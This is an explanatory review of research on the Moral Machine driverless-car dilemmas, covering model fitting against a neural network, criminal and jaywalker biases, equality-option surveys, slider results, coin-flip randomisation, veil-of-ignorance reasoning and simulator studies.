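No model could get close to 100%, because people gave different answers to the same dilemma. The ceiling is the score from predicting the most common answer to each dilemma. It is somewhat too high, because the researchers scored these predictions on the same answers they had used to make them. If only one person had answered a dilemma, for example, the prediction would always be right.

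Most of the accuracy comes from the hybrid. The later rules together add twelve correct predictions per thousand, but they matter because they correct large errors in particular kinds of dilemma, where the hybrid often predicted the wrong choice.

### Why they corrected the model against a network

The usual way to improve a model is to find the cases where it differs most from the data and work out what it has missed. In a large data set with many different dilemmas, though, the biggest differences are often errors in the data. Agrawal and colleagues express the problem as an equation, in which the "true answer" is the share of people who would choose a side if there were no noise:

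average squared gap between model and data = average squared gap between model and true answer + variance of the noise

The researchers therefore trained a neural network on the same answers and compared the simple model with the network's predictions. The network also makes errors, but these shrink as the data grow, while the noise in any single dilemma remains. Once the network's errors are small enough, its predictions are closer to the true answer than the raw data are. The researchers could not observe that point directly, so they assumed they had reached it when the network began to outperform the simple models. In an earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the network needed roughly 100,000 answers to do so.

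The network received 42 facts about each dilemma: the characters on both sides, which side the car was heading for, and the signal. It had more than 3,000 adjustable numbers and no built-in theory of how people choose.

One dilemma shows why the method helps. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and can swerve into a dog and three cats. In the data, 99.4% of 649 people let the car kill the four humans. The hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, with equal numbers of humans and animals and no signals, in which between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans. Anyone correcting the model against the raw data would have started by trying to explain an apparent preference for animals over humans that doesn't appear in the similar dilemmas.

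The researchers call this result noise, but it can't be ordinary chance. If 25.5% of people would kill the humans, a sample of 649 would almost always be within four points of that figure. A recording fault or a large number of automated answers seems more likely. Other dilemmas have the same problem, including one in which none of 1,124 people killed the left-hand group, although the network predicted that 44% would. So some of the forty million answers are probably corrupt. Such cases should barely affect averages over millions of answers, but they could badly mislead anyone who looks up a single dilemma.

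Agrawal and colleagues also tried a more automatic method that started with 1,562 features and combinations of features and repeatedly discarded those without a clear effect. It ended with 181 features and an accuracy of 0.758, lower than they had reached after one round of studying the network's disagreements.

### The jaywalker and the cat

The hybrid's worst mistakes involved humans who were jaywalking and animals that were crossing legally. In one case from the earlier version of the study, a man is crossing on red in the path of the car, and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. About 69% of people spared the man. The simple model predicted 31%, and the network predicted 73%.

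The simple model went wrong because it adds up every factor. The man lost points for jaywalking on a red light, and more points because the car had to swerve to save him. These penalties outweighed his advantage over the cat and left him 0.81 behind on the softmax scale, whereas people's actual choices put him 0.81 ahead. People evidently did not treat the red light and the swerve as reasons to kill a man instead of a cat.

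Agrawal and colleagues repaired the model with a flat rule: when a dilemma sets humans against animals, the humans get a bonus, whatever the signal and the direction of the car. Later rounds let the bonus vary with the circumstances. The weights of their final model give this sum for the man and the cat:

| Part of the sum | Effect on the man's lead |
|---|---|
| Utility of the man minus utility of the cat | +0.054 |
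| The man is jaywalking and the cat is not | −1.115 |
| The car must swerve to save the man | −0.427 |
| Humans against animals | +1.034 |
| Extra because the human is in the car's path, is jaywalking, or both | +1.330 |
| Total | +0.876 |

A lead of 0.876 means a 71% chance of sparing the man, close to the real figure. Without the two human-against-animal terms, the chance would be 18%.

The utilities alone are not a ranking of worth, because the model adds separate terms for humans against animals, and these account for nearly all of the preference for humans. In the final model, a man has a utility of 0.339, a dog 0.333 and an elderly man 0.271, although respondents did not value dogs that highly. With 21 groups of such terms, the final model has more than 200 weights, so it is "readable" only in the sense that a patient person can look up the reason for a prediction.

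Many people would defend "humans before animals" after reflection, but its form in the model may partly reflect the model's design. Each character has a single utility, so a cat's utility has to fit both the dilemmas where the choice is between the cat and a man and those where the cat is an extra victim beside a woman. A flat bonus may partly make up for the limits of simply adding utilities.

The same doubt applies to the other contrasts that Agrawal and colleagues added in the first round, which covered age, gender, fitness, status and number. These contrasts match the methods the Moral Machine team used to generate dilemmas. The site never described those methods to visitors, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people noticed the contrasts for themselves. That is plausible, but a model can also predict more accurately by distinguishing which method produced a dilemma, even if nobody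 had a rule about that contrast in mind.

### Criminals against dogs

The network's disagreements also pointed to three subtler patterns. To check that these were not quirks of one data set, Agrawal and colleagues ran preregistered experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the answers. They recruited 2,086 people on Mechanical Turk and paid them 50 cents each to judge 28 dilemmas. Five were attention checks that offered a choice between saving everyone and killing everyone. The researchers excluded participants who chose to kill everyone more than once.

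On the original site, the human-before-animal rule often failed when the human was a criminal. People spared a criminal over a dog between 37% and 56% of the time, depending on the signal and the car's direction, compared with 61% to 82% for a homeless person. In the new experiment, paid participants chose between a dog and either a criminal, a homeless man, an elderly man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminals 11% to 28% less often than the others, a gap of 9 to 24 percentage points, and all eighteen comparisons were statistically significant. But at least 63% still chose the criminal over the dog in every version. The experiment therefore replicated the weaker preference for saving criminals, but not the original site's low rates of saving them.

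The researchers interpret this as dehumanisation, in which people exclude criminals from a protection they give to other humans. They accept that a wish to punish, or a belief that a criminal's death does less harm, may also play a part, but argue that the criminal's low utility already accounts for both. The exclusion appears to be only partial, because in the final model the term for criminals against animals cancels about 70% of the basic bonus for being human. This assumes that the model's terms apply together, which gives figures close to the real ones.

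Whether this is a bias depends on what people would say if asked. The site didn't describe the crime, so a visitor could imagine a shoplifter or a murderer. Some people may believe on principle that a murderer has a weaker claim to be saved, but few would say that a shoplifter has a weaker claim than a dog. A judgment based only on the word "criminal" looks more like a heuristic than a principle.

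### Children who jaywalk

Respondents were lenient towards children who crossed on red, but less so if an adult was with them. On the original site, people spared a jaywalking boy over an elderly man 64% of the time when the boy was in the car's path. When an ordinary man accompanied each of them, they spared the boy's side 52% of the time. The drop was 11 to 13 points in the other three versions with jaywalking children, which varied the characters' sex and the car's direction. When the child's side was crossing legally or there was no signal, adding the adults changed the result by at most three points.

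On the softmax scale, the adult's presence lowered jaywalking children's scores by about 0.5 and other children's by no more than about 0.2. The smaller differences for other children are therefore not simply due to a lack of room near 100%.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the pattern by responsibility. On one theory of punishment, people who knowingly break a law give up some of its protection, so an adult loses protection that a child who doesn't understand the rule keeps. In the new experiment, the researchers predicted a difference in four comparisons and none in eight others. They were right about three of the four and seven of the eight. However, the percentages in their supplement show participants saving accompanied children *more* often, which contradicts both the text and the data from the site. Swapped column headings would explain this, but until someone checks, the original site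 provides the better evidence.

Of the three patterns, this one looks most like a principle, because the leniency depends on a fact that could justify it. But the principle doesn't fully fit the result, since a child who follows an adult across on red is no guiltier than a child alone, and may be less guilty. The site made respondents judge each group as a whole, so those who wanted to blame the adult could do so only by choosing to kill the child too. The leniency may therefore be principled, and its disappearance when an adult is present may result from the site's design.

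### Crossings without signals

When there was no signal, site visitors treated women and athletes in the car's path as halfway between legal crossers and jaywalkers, but they did not treat men or large people this way. When the car was heading for a man and could swerve into a woman, they spared him in 19% of cases without a signal, compared with 39% for the average of his legal and illegal crossings. For a woman in the car's path, the corresponding figures were 51% and 50%.

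Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people deny lower-valued individuals the benefit of the doubt. They suggest this is motivated reasoning, in which respondents who want to save the woman persuade themselves that the man was probably crossing illegally. All eight of their predictions for the new experiment held, with differences in the four comparisons for men and large people and no significant difference in the four for women and athletes.

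The result is solid, but a simpler explanation fits the site's figures, in which three in five respondents follow the signal whenever there is one and the others ignore it. The signal favours the man in half of the cases that have one, so the followers spare him 50% of the time. The others spare him 19% of the time, as they do without a signal. The combined average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 19%, or about 38%, against an observed 39%. For the woman, the same calculation gives 50%, as observed. It also comes within about one percentage point of the site's figures for elderly people and for athletes against large people.

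On this account, nobody makes assumptions about the man's guilt. Many people go by the law when it applies. Without a signal, the man loses because the remaining considerations, sparing women and not swerving, both count against him. The preference for women and athletes may still be a bias, but the apparent denial of the benefit of the doubt could come from averaging the choices of different kinds of people.

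### Looking inside a network

Agrawal and colleagues used a network to improve a formula and then relied on the formula. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, instead built a network small enough to examine. It was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with only two layers and about 104,000 adjustable numbers. It correctly predicted 77.1% of answers from people who had completed the site's optional survey, very close to the earlier study's 76.8%, although the two studies used different parts of the data. A larger version reached only 77.5%, so making the network bigger seems to improve its predictions little.

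To measure each character's influence, the researchers generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and estimated how much a character's presence on one side changed the network's preference for that side. A pregnant woman raised it by 12 percentage points and a baby in a stroller by 11. A criminal lowered it by 10, an elderly woman by 6 and a cat by 5. These average effects are a poor guide to a direct choice between two characters. The elderly woman ranks below the cat here, as she does in Agrawal and colleagues' utilities, but in the earlier study 67% of people spared an elderly woman who was jaywalking in the car's path over a cat that was crossing legally.

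Goel and colleagues also looked for where in the network particular preferences arise. The preference against criminals, which they call "legality" bias although it has nothing to do with jaywalking, appeared almost entirely in the first layer. The preference for humans over animals appeared mainly in the second. This fits the earlier formula, in which a criminal has a low utility of his own, while the human bonus depends on who is on the other side. This evidence is only suggestive because it rests on correlations between the network's attention patterns and its choices. In a more direct test, the researchers switched off 45 units that seemed to encode the characters' moral weights. The network's agreement with a score based on those weights fell only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so most of the computation must happen elsewhere or have backups.

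The researchers hope that locating a bias will make it possible to remove it from the network. Someone would still have to decide which preferences are biases, because the network learned to devalue criminals in the same way that it learned to favour children, and from the same responses.

### Scoring people against ethical theories

Another way to separate principles from biases is to start with ethical theories and see whose choices fit them. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, did this for 51,122 respondents who had answered all thirteen dilemmas and played only once. They turned six theories into rules that a computer could check:

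| Theory | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sentient utilitarianism | Save the most lives, animals included |
| Classical utilitarianism | Save the most human lives |
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Save the most remaining years of human life |
| Agent-centred deontology | Sacrifice the passengers rather than pedestrians |
| Patient-centred deontology | The same, but if that is impossible, do not swerve |
| Contractarian deontology | Save pedestrians who are crossing legally |

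A respondent's score for a theory is the percentage of their choices that clearly follow its rule. The researchers marked a choice as ambiguous if the rule gave no answer, such as when everyone is jaywalking. They then used the scores to simulate a parliament of moral theories voting on what the car should do.

The rules are precise but depend on some debatable assumptions. To count years of life, Kuilman and colleagues assumed that children are 10, adults 35 and elderly people 60, and that everyone lives to 85. A child then has 75 years left and an elderly person 25, so one child counts as much as three elderly people, a trade-off that the site's age dilemmas never tested.

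A high score also doesn't show that someone holds the theory, because one choice can fit several theories. A person who spares a girl instead of an elderly woman may be counting years of life, or may just like children. The researchers warn that the results depend heavily on how they wrote the rules, and that they left out virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, because it is so hard to formalise.

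They left gender, fitness and social status out of the scoring because none of their six theories distinguishes between people on those grounds. Respondents' preferences for sparing women, athletes and executives are therefore the clearest candidates for bias. The preferences for sparing more lives, the young and legal crossers each match at least one theory. These preferences might still be heuristics, but people could defend them on reflection.

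A formula fitted to everyone at once hides individual differences, just as an AMCE does, so both the scores and the formulas would be more informative with more answers from each person. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) fits a separate model to each participant's choices about which patient should receive a kidney, on the grounds that moral judgments vary substantially between people. The models allow for shortcuts, such as ignoring differences below a threshold or simply counting the points in each patient's favour, and they predict choices at least as well as the standard methods tested against them. The Moral Machine data are poorly suited to this approach because most people answered only a dozen or so dilemmas.

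## What changes when people may answer that lives count equally

If respondents' preferences for women, athletes and executives are biases, people might drop them when allowed to answer that lives count equally. The Moral Machine didn't offer that answer, so a visitor who thought a driverless car should ignore gender still had to choose whether it killed the woman or the man, and the analysis counted that choice for or against women.

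Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this forced-choice design makes people look keener on unequal treatment than they are, because asking whether a car should kill men or women assumes that it should treat them differently. If the site had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, they say, the combined answers might well show a racial bias, but they wouldn't show that people want to share the road with racist cars. Bigman and Gray accept that people often discriminate and that forced choices can teach psychologists about moral thinking, but they dispute that such choices show how people want cars to be programmed.

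### Three experiments

For their first study, Bigman and Gray used the online panel Prolific to recruit samples that roughly matched the American and British populations on age, gender and ethnicity. The analysis covers 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. They answered eight written questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's factors except species. The questions were about general policy rather than a particular crash. One asked whether self-driving cars should kill children and save elderly people, or kill elderly people and save children. Bigman and Gray gave 1,129 randomly chosen participants only those two options. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

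People given two options favoured the same sides as visitors to the site, but by much larger margins. On gender, 87.7% chose to save women, while visitors to the Moral Machine did so in only about 56% of contests. This gap is unsurprising because the survey question mentioned only gender, so even a slight preference could decide the answer. On the site, the signals and the car's course also influenced people. Among those given three options, 97.9% chose equal treatment, so at most 2.1% chose to save women.

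The word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, which might have made the third more attractive. In the second study, Bigman and Gray therefore gave 843 Americans from Mechanical Turk a blunter third option, in which the car decides whom to kill and whom to save without considering whether the person is, for example, a man or a woman.

The table shows the results for all eight questions. "Most common" means that more people chose equal treatment than chose either side. The figures for age and number come from the paper's supplement, as quoted by Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024). They report that the supplement accidentally swaps the second study's figures for saving more and saving fewer people, and that Bigman confirmed the error.

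| Question | Majority choice with two options | Equal treatment, first wording | Equal treatment, blunter wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | Women (87.7%) | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Fit or unfit | Fit | Most common | 88.8% |
| Higher or lower status | Higher | Most common | 84.7% |
| Children or elderly people | Children (96.1%) | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Law-abiding or lawless | Law-abiding | Most common | Under half (53.1% saved the law-abiding) |
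| More or fewer people | More (99.6%) | 39.7% | 17.9% |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians | Most common | Most common |
| Staying on course or swerving | Staying on course | Most common | Most common |

The question about numbers gives some reason to be cautious about the first wording. Under that wording, nearly 40% of respondents wanted cars to treat few and many lives equally. Taken literally, that would let a car kill five people to save one, but some respondents may only have meant that every life has the same worth. When the wording made the policy clearer, the share fell by more than half.

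Bigman and Gray also excluded 647 of 2,999 participants in the first study for failing attention checks, one of which asked whether the survey had offered an option to treat people equally. Anyone who overlooked that option couldn't have chosen it and would probably have failed the check, so the exclusions may have raised the measured support for equality. But the exclusions can't explain the result on gender. Even if all 647 people had been in the three-option group and rejected equality, 64% of that group would still have chosen it on gender, and about 51% on age.

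The third study was also a forced choice, in which 993 Americans picked which of two cars to allow on the road. One car based its decisions only on structural features, such as the number of people at risk and whether the car had to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9% of the votes. This is strong evidence against a car that uses all of these personal features, but weaker evidence against using age, because participants who wanted a car to consider age but not gender or status had no such car to vote for.

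Bigman and Gray add that equal treatment would be easy to build. A car doesn't need to understand equality to ignore gender and social class, because its makers can choose not to equip it to detect them.

### The reply from the Moral Machine team

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, which *Nature* published alongside the criticism, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agree that the way a question is asked can affect the answers, but they argue that this also applies to the survey that offered the option to treat people equally. They say the option sounded attractive partly because it left out the deaths. Hardly anyone would find the same policy appealing if it were described, just as accurately, as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

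The second study's wording lies somewhere between these two descriptions, and it already reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. (The printed reply misstates this as a fall "by 16 percentage points to 27%", but the accepted manuscript has the correct range.) Support fell by 16 points on age and 22 on number. A harsher wording might reduce support further, and it is hard to say which wording would be neutral.

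Awad and colleagues also suspect that people answer such surveys in the way that looks best. People have to endorse discrimination openly to tick "kill men and save women", but they can click on a picture of a crash without endorsing any general rule. The eight survey questions also can't show how much weight people give one feature when it conflicts with another, because each question deals with a single feature in isolation. The Moral Machine was built to pose such conflicts, though its dilemmas seldom set one personal feature against another.

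These are good reasons not to take the 77.3% for age at face value. They apply much less to the result on gender, where support for equality fell by only five points and remained above 90%. Wording alone may not explain the fall on other questions, because the two studies sampled different people. The first had broad American and British samples, while the second had Americans from Mechanical Turk whose average age was 35, and younger people may be more willing to put the young first.

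### The sliders

The team had another answer, from a part of the website it had not yet analysed in print. After thirteen dilemmas, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and anyone who thought age shouldn't matter could set the slider to the middle. No option mentioned killing or equality.

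Awad and colleagues report the final slider positions for 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page. The preferences for sparing humans, more lives, the young and legal crossers persisted. Equality was not the most common position on any of these four, but it was on gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving, where the site's dilemmas had shown only weak preferences.

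Status was the exception, because people clearly favoured higher-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues conclude that the choices in the dilemmas may have reflected an implicit bias against people of low status, and that the same users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it. They thereby concede the critics' main point for one of the nine factors.

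However, each slider started at the software's rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the thirteen choices they had just made. A user who had spared the young in both age dilemmas would have found the age slider already set well towards the baby, and moving it to the middle would have meant going back on those choices. Paulo and colleagues suggest that a wish to be consistent may have kept people from moving the sliders to the middle. They also point out that the team did not design the sliders as a test of equality and only later interpreted them as one.

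Awad and colleagues tried to account for the starting positions by reanalysing each slider using only the people who had moved it. The results were similar. But the number of people who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, so for at least one slider, about two thirds of people left it where the software had put it. People who did move a slider may also have stopped closer to the starting point than they would have if it had begun in the middle.

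All of this would tend to reduce support for equality on factors where people's earlier choices had been lopsided. A slider result that favors equality is therefore stronger evidence than one that goes against it. The result for status is the most convincing, because users went against both the slider's starting position and their own recent answers. The results for gender and fitness add less, because many users had probably spared different sides in different dilemmas, which would have started those sliders near the middle.

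The page also differed from the survey by inviting people to explain the choices they had made, whereas Bigman and Gray asked how to program every car. Someone could truthfully say that age had mattered to them in the dilemmas and still oppose a car that takes age into account.

Even so, the results from the sliders and the blunter survey match on most factors. In both, people want a car to save more lives and to ignore gender, fitness and status. They also lean towards sparing people who obey the law, though only by a narrow majority in the survey. The clear conflict is over age. People using the sliders still favoured the young, while 61% of the survey's participants wanted cars to ignore age.

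### Could people simply have ignored age?

Awad and colleagues argue that people who wanted cars to ignore age could have expressed this on the site by ignoring age in their own choices. If millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero.

The two groups always differed in something besides age that a visitor could use to decide. In just one version out of nine, the only other difference was the car's course, and a visitor could still follow the rule "never swerve". Because the software set the car's course at random, a visitor who did so would have spared the young half of the time and added nothing to the AMCE.

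The published data allow an estimate of how many people could have behaved this way. At crossings without signals, according to figures from Agrawal and colleagues, respondents spared a boy over an elderly man 93% of the time when the car could stay on course and 83% when it had to swerve. Age-blind respondents would have kept the car on course or picked at random. The 10-point gap could come from 10% of respondents who refused to swerve. The 7% who killed the boy when staying on course would have saved him could be half of a group of 14% who picked at random. So at most about 24% of respondents were age-blind in this dilemma.

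For a woman against a man, the corresponding figures were 81% and 51%, and the same calculation gives a maximum of 68% who ignored gender. The forced choices therefore contain some information about equality, which makes the reply stronger on this point than it first looks. They are compatible with a large majority who ignored gender, but not with a majority who ignored age.

The other 76% do not necessarily want cars to take age into account. A respondent who would vote for age-blind cars still has to click on a picture. She might follow the signal if there is one and otherwise spare the younger side. If half of the dilemmas have signals, she would spare the young in half of those and in all of the rest, or 75% overall. That gives an AMCE of 0.50, close to the published 0.49. Not all real respondents followed this rule, since many spared children who were jaywalking. But the published figure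 could have come from people who all opposed programming cars by age.

### A hidden preference, a tie-breaker or an improvised answer

People may have a settled view that a car should ignore some feature but be unable to express it with only two options. If so, support for equality should stay high however researchers word the third option. Gender fits this pattern well, with 97.9% support under the first wording and 92.6% under the second.

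People's forced answers may also be real second choices. The 87.7% who saved women were clearly not guessing, because random answers would have split evenly. They seem to have had a mild preference, which they used as a tie-breaker and happily gave up once they could choose equality. This explains why the forced answers were so lopsided, and it is compatible with a settled view in favour of equality. Forced choice therefore doesn't create the preference, but it is a mistake to treat a second choice as a first one. Knowing people's second choice would be useful if the first were unavailable, but a manufacturer can always leave gender out of a car's program.

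The remaining possibility is that many people have no settled view and work out an answer from whatever options they see. Awad and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that the two methods may draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences". Age fits this reading better than gender. With two options, 96.1% saved children, but when a third option was added, 22.2% did so under the first wording and 38.8% under the second. Some of that variation may come from differences between the samples, but if most people had a settled opinion in either direction, the results should have varied less.

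The experiments can't fully separate these explanations. Bigman and Gray gave the two formats to different people, so their results show how the averages changed but not which individuals would have changed their answers. In the Moral Machine, the same people answered both kinds of question, but always the dilemmas first. A better test would give the same people both formats in random order, some weeks apart, and let them explain any contradiction. People with a hidden preference should still choose equality after thinking about it, while people who had improvised might settle on either answer.

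### Saying what the car would do

An instruction to treat people equally doesn't tell a car what to do when it must hit someone. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) examine this gap in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, where they replace equality with impartiality in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense. A choice is impartial with respect to gender if gender doesn't influence it. Impartiality rules out some reasons for a choice but doesn't supply others, so the car also needs a decision rule.

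Several rules are impartial but have different results. If a car is heading for a woman and can swerve only into a man, a rule of never swerving kills the woman, while a coin flip gives each of them an even chance of surviving. Sometimes one rule isn't enough. Suppose a car is about to hit a mother and her child, and can swerve left and kill only the child or right and kill only the mother. Never swerving would kill both when one could be saved. The researchers suggest that the car could first rule out any option that kills more people than necessary, and then choose at random between the remaining two.

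In a test of three decision rules, 102 people from Prolific each answered nine questions. The questions combined each rule with three pairs of victims (a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, a child and an elderly person). The rule, offered as the third option, was to stay on course, to choose at random, or to alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next.

Participants chose the impartial option 90% of the time for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% for age, where they saved the child in the other 59% of cases. Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules at 76%, followed by choosing at random at 67% and alternating at 61%. Some people may have chosen staying on course because they dislike swerving, not because they value impartiality, but that wouldn't explain why most people also accepted choosing at random.

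The sample is small, and the margin of error on the age figure could be as much as ten points either way, but 41% is still well below the 61% and 77% in the earlier survey. Paulo and colleagues think the difference may come from the wording. The earlier survey asked directly about ignoring age or treating people equally, while theirs described what the car would do. If so, some people who support equality between young and old in general withdraw that support when they see what it involves. The results for gender and status held up much better, even though this test avoided the attractive word "equally".

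### Coin flips that cost lives

A coin flip between one man and one woman kills one person either way. When the choice is between one person and two, a coin flip kills the two half of the time, so more people die on average than if the two were always spared. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) used this harder case to see how much people were willing to give up for an even chance.

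In the first experiment, students in a German laboratory earned an average of €8.70 each for a tedious task. The computer then put them into groups of four. One member of each group had to choose whether to take the earnings of one person, take those of two others, or let the computer pick between these outcomes at random. In a hypothetical version, nobody lost any money.

When the stakes were hypothetical, 56% of 52 deciders took the money from the one person and 35% chose the random draw. With real money, the figures among 50 deciders were 48% and 46%. Bodenschatz and colleagues think this suggests that real consequences make people more willing to randomise, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The experiment does show that many people still choose a random draw when someone will actually lose money as a result.

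Some of them might only have wanted to avoid responsibility. But they could not use the coin flip to stay ignorant of the result, because the deciders knew they would learn who had lost the money. The researchers also asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among the three decisions according to how moral each one was. Half of the students gave the most points to randomising, and 46% to taking the money from only one person. So some people regard the coin flip as the right thing to do, although these students' opinions don't prove what motivated the deciders.

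The researchers then gave 389 Americans a case in which an empty self-driving car must kill either one bystander or two. About 68% chose to kill the one, and 31% chose a random draw, even though the instructions spelled out that the draw had a 50% chance of killing two people. Bigman and Gray's survey had found 18% to 40% in favour of treating few and many lives equally, which had looked like a misunderstanding. The new result suggests that a sizeable minority does believe the lone bystander deserves a chance too. Most participants still preferred to save more lives when they had a third option, but more people reject that preference than the Moral Machine's forced choices suggest.

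Randomising was more popular when the better outcome was less obvious. Another 372 people read about a hospital algorithm that had to send its only available specialist to one of two COVID-19 patients. One was 50 years old with a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85% chance. A random draw was chosen by 51%, while 32% saved the older patient and 17% the younger. If the survey had forced a choice, the 51% would have had to pick a patient, and anyone who saw only the totals would have thought they favoured youth or better odds.

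People can also regard a random choice as fairer than the one they would make. In an online survey of 330 people reported in *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, slightly more respondents preferred decisions based on ethical rules, but respondents considered randomising the most just and morally right. Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, examines randomising as a way to ease the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described, since a car that chose at random would at least give its passengers a chance of being spared.

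### Choosing without knowing who you are

A coin flip is impartial because it ignores who the victims are. The philosopher John Rawls proposed another way to be impartial, in which people choose a rule from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which of the affected people they will be. Even if they think only of their own interests, they can't favour their own group because they don't know which one it is.

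The two methods give different answers. Suppose a car must kill either one person or two, and you have an equal chance of being any of the three. Your chance of survival is two thirds if the car saves the two and one half if it flips a coin. Behind the veil, you therefore have reason to prefer saving more lives. If the choice is between one man and one woman, your chance is one half whatever the car does, so you have no reason to prefer either. If it is between a child with 75 years left to live and an elderly person with 25, your chance is again one half. But you can expect 37.5 more years of life if the car always saves the child, 25 if it flips a coin, and 12.5 if it always saves the elderly person.

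*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports experiments in which participants who first went through this kind of reasoning made more choices that benefited the greatest number, including on a policy for driverless cars and in a real decision about giving to charity. The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations, such as people repeating a number they had just seen or taking someone else's perspective.

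Huang, Bernhard and colleagues also applied the method to age, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they asked Americans who should get a scarce ventilator, and asked some of them to imagine not knowing whether they were the younger or the older patient. This made people more willing to save the younger patient, both in a first study of 414 people and in a second of 1,276. Older participants had opposed favouring the young, but behind the veil they supported it.

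This may help explain why people disagree about age but not about gender. Old people were once young, so a rule that favours the young can treat whole lives alike even though it treats two people in a crash differently. A rule that favours women can't be defended this way. Some of those who saved the child when they could have chosen impartiality may have reasoned like this, and would not see their choice as discrimination.

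But the calculation assumes that the car should save as many years of life as possible. Someone who thinks an elderly person's claim to the next ten years is as strong as a child's claim to the next seventy would still want the coin flip. People may also feel differently about a hospital giving its last ventilator to a younger patient than about a car swerving into a pensioner.

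## Whether the answers carry over to risk, simulators and real traffic

Adding an equality option changed the answers people could give but not the rest of the dilemma. The Moral Machine assumes that the car identifies everyone correctly and that whichever group it hits is certain to die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but say they needed them to keep the project tractable. The arithmetic supports this, because giving each of the two groups three possible chances of dying would have increased the number of scenarios from 26 million to about 230 million, even without any uncertainty about whether the figure on the crossing is a child.

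Visitors also saw the scene from above and could take as long as they liked to decide. Other researchers have since put people in driving simulators, given them little time to decide, and replaced certain death with a risk of death. Only some of the preferences found in the Moral Machine hold up well under these changes.

### Behind a virtual wheel

Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, tested 216 people in Germany using virtual-reality headsets and analysed the choices of the 189 who passed the training and finished the experiment. Two thirds were men, and the average age was 24. Each participant sat alone in a virtual car travelling at 36 km/h and could only switch lanes. When obstacles appeared in both lanes, the participant had four seconds to switch or stay. The program then locked the steering to prevent anyone from trying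 to drive between the obstacles, and the screen went black just before the impact.

| Options | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Hit one adult, or two, four or six | 95% hit the one |
| Hit a child, or an adult or elderly person | About 90% saved the child |
| Hit an adult or an elderly person | 72% saved the adult |
| Hit a kneeling or a standing adult | 62% saved the kneeling one |
| Hit a child or a kneeling adult | 79% saved the child |
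| Hit two people on the road, or one on the sidewalk | 85% drove onto the sidewalk |
| Hit three to seven people on the road, or one on the sidewalk | About 92% drove onto the sidewalk |
| Hit two people, or drive towards a chasm | 52% drove towards the chasm |
| Hit five to seven people, or drive towards a chasm | About 70% drove towards the chasm |

The figure for children is close to that on the Moral Machine, where 83% to 93% of visitors spared a boy over an elderly man at crossings without signals. The site's overall figure for sparing the young, 74.5%, is lower partly because it includes dilemmas in which the young were jaywalking.

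Being on the sidewalk protected pedestrians surprisingly little in the simulator. They had good reason to expect safety there, but only 2.6% of participants never drove onto it. Moral Machine users, however, gave a fair amount of weight to whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The two results may be compatible, because nothing in the simulator suggested that the people on the road had done anything wrong. Bergmann and colleagues think participants might choose differently if the people on the road were plainly careless, but they did not test this.

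Participants facing the chasm seem more generous than respondents to the earlier survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, who approved of self-sacrificing cars but preferred to buy one that protected its passengers. Each participant in the simulator faced all six group sizes, so the researchers could also see how individuals behaved. About 39% always drove towards the chasm, 20% never did, and 17% did so only once the group reached a certain size. The other 24% followed no consistent pattern.

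Nobody was in danger, though, and Bergmann and colleagues accept that the simulation probably didn't trigger real survival responses. Participants were also steering for themselves in a single emergency. Someone could make a brave choice there and still refuse to buy a car that would make the same choice for them on every trip.

### Virtual reality, screens and text

Comparing different studies is a rough way to find out whether the format matters. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared formats directly in *How does the method change what we measure?* In their first experiment, 85 people, mostly students, chose which of two obstacles to spare. The obstacles were animals or people of different ages and genders. Everyone did 20 trials with a realistic three-dimensional road and 20 with text and simple markers on a grey background. About half wore a headset and had just over four seconds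 per choice, while the others used an ordinary screen without a time limit.

In a second experiment, 93 people made all their choices in virtual reality, some at the same speed and some with only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to respond. Across the two experiments, participants saved children in about 90% of cases, women in about 60% and elderly people in about 10%.

Only extreme time pressure clearly weakened the preferences. The researchers measured each preference in log-odds, the scale the softmax models use to express one side's lead over the other. With four seconds to choose, being a child added 8.1 to a potential victim's score and being elderly subtracted 6.9. Cutting the time reduced these effects by 3.0 and 2.5, but age still had a large effect. Participants may have pressed the wrong button or mistaken a child for an adult, or they may have had no time to think about the ethics. The experiment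 can't distinguish between these explanations.

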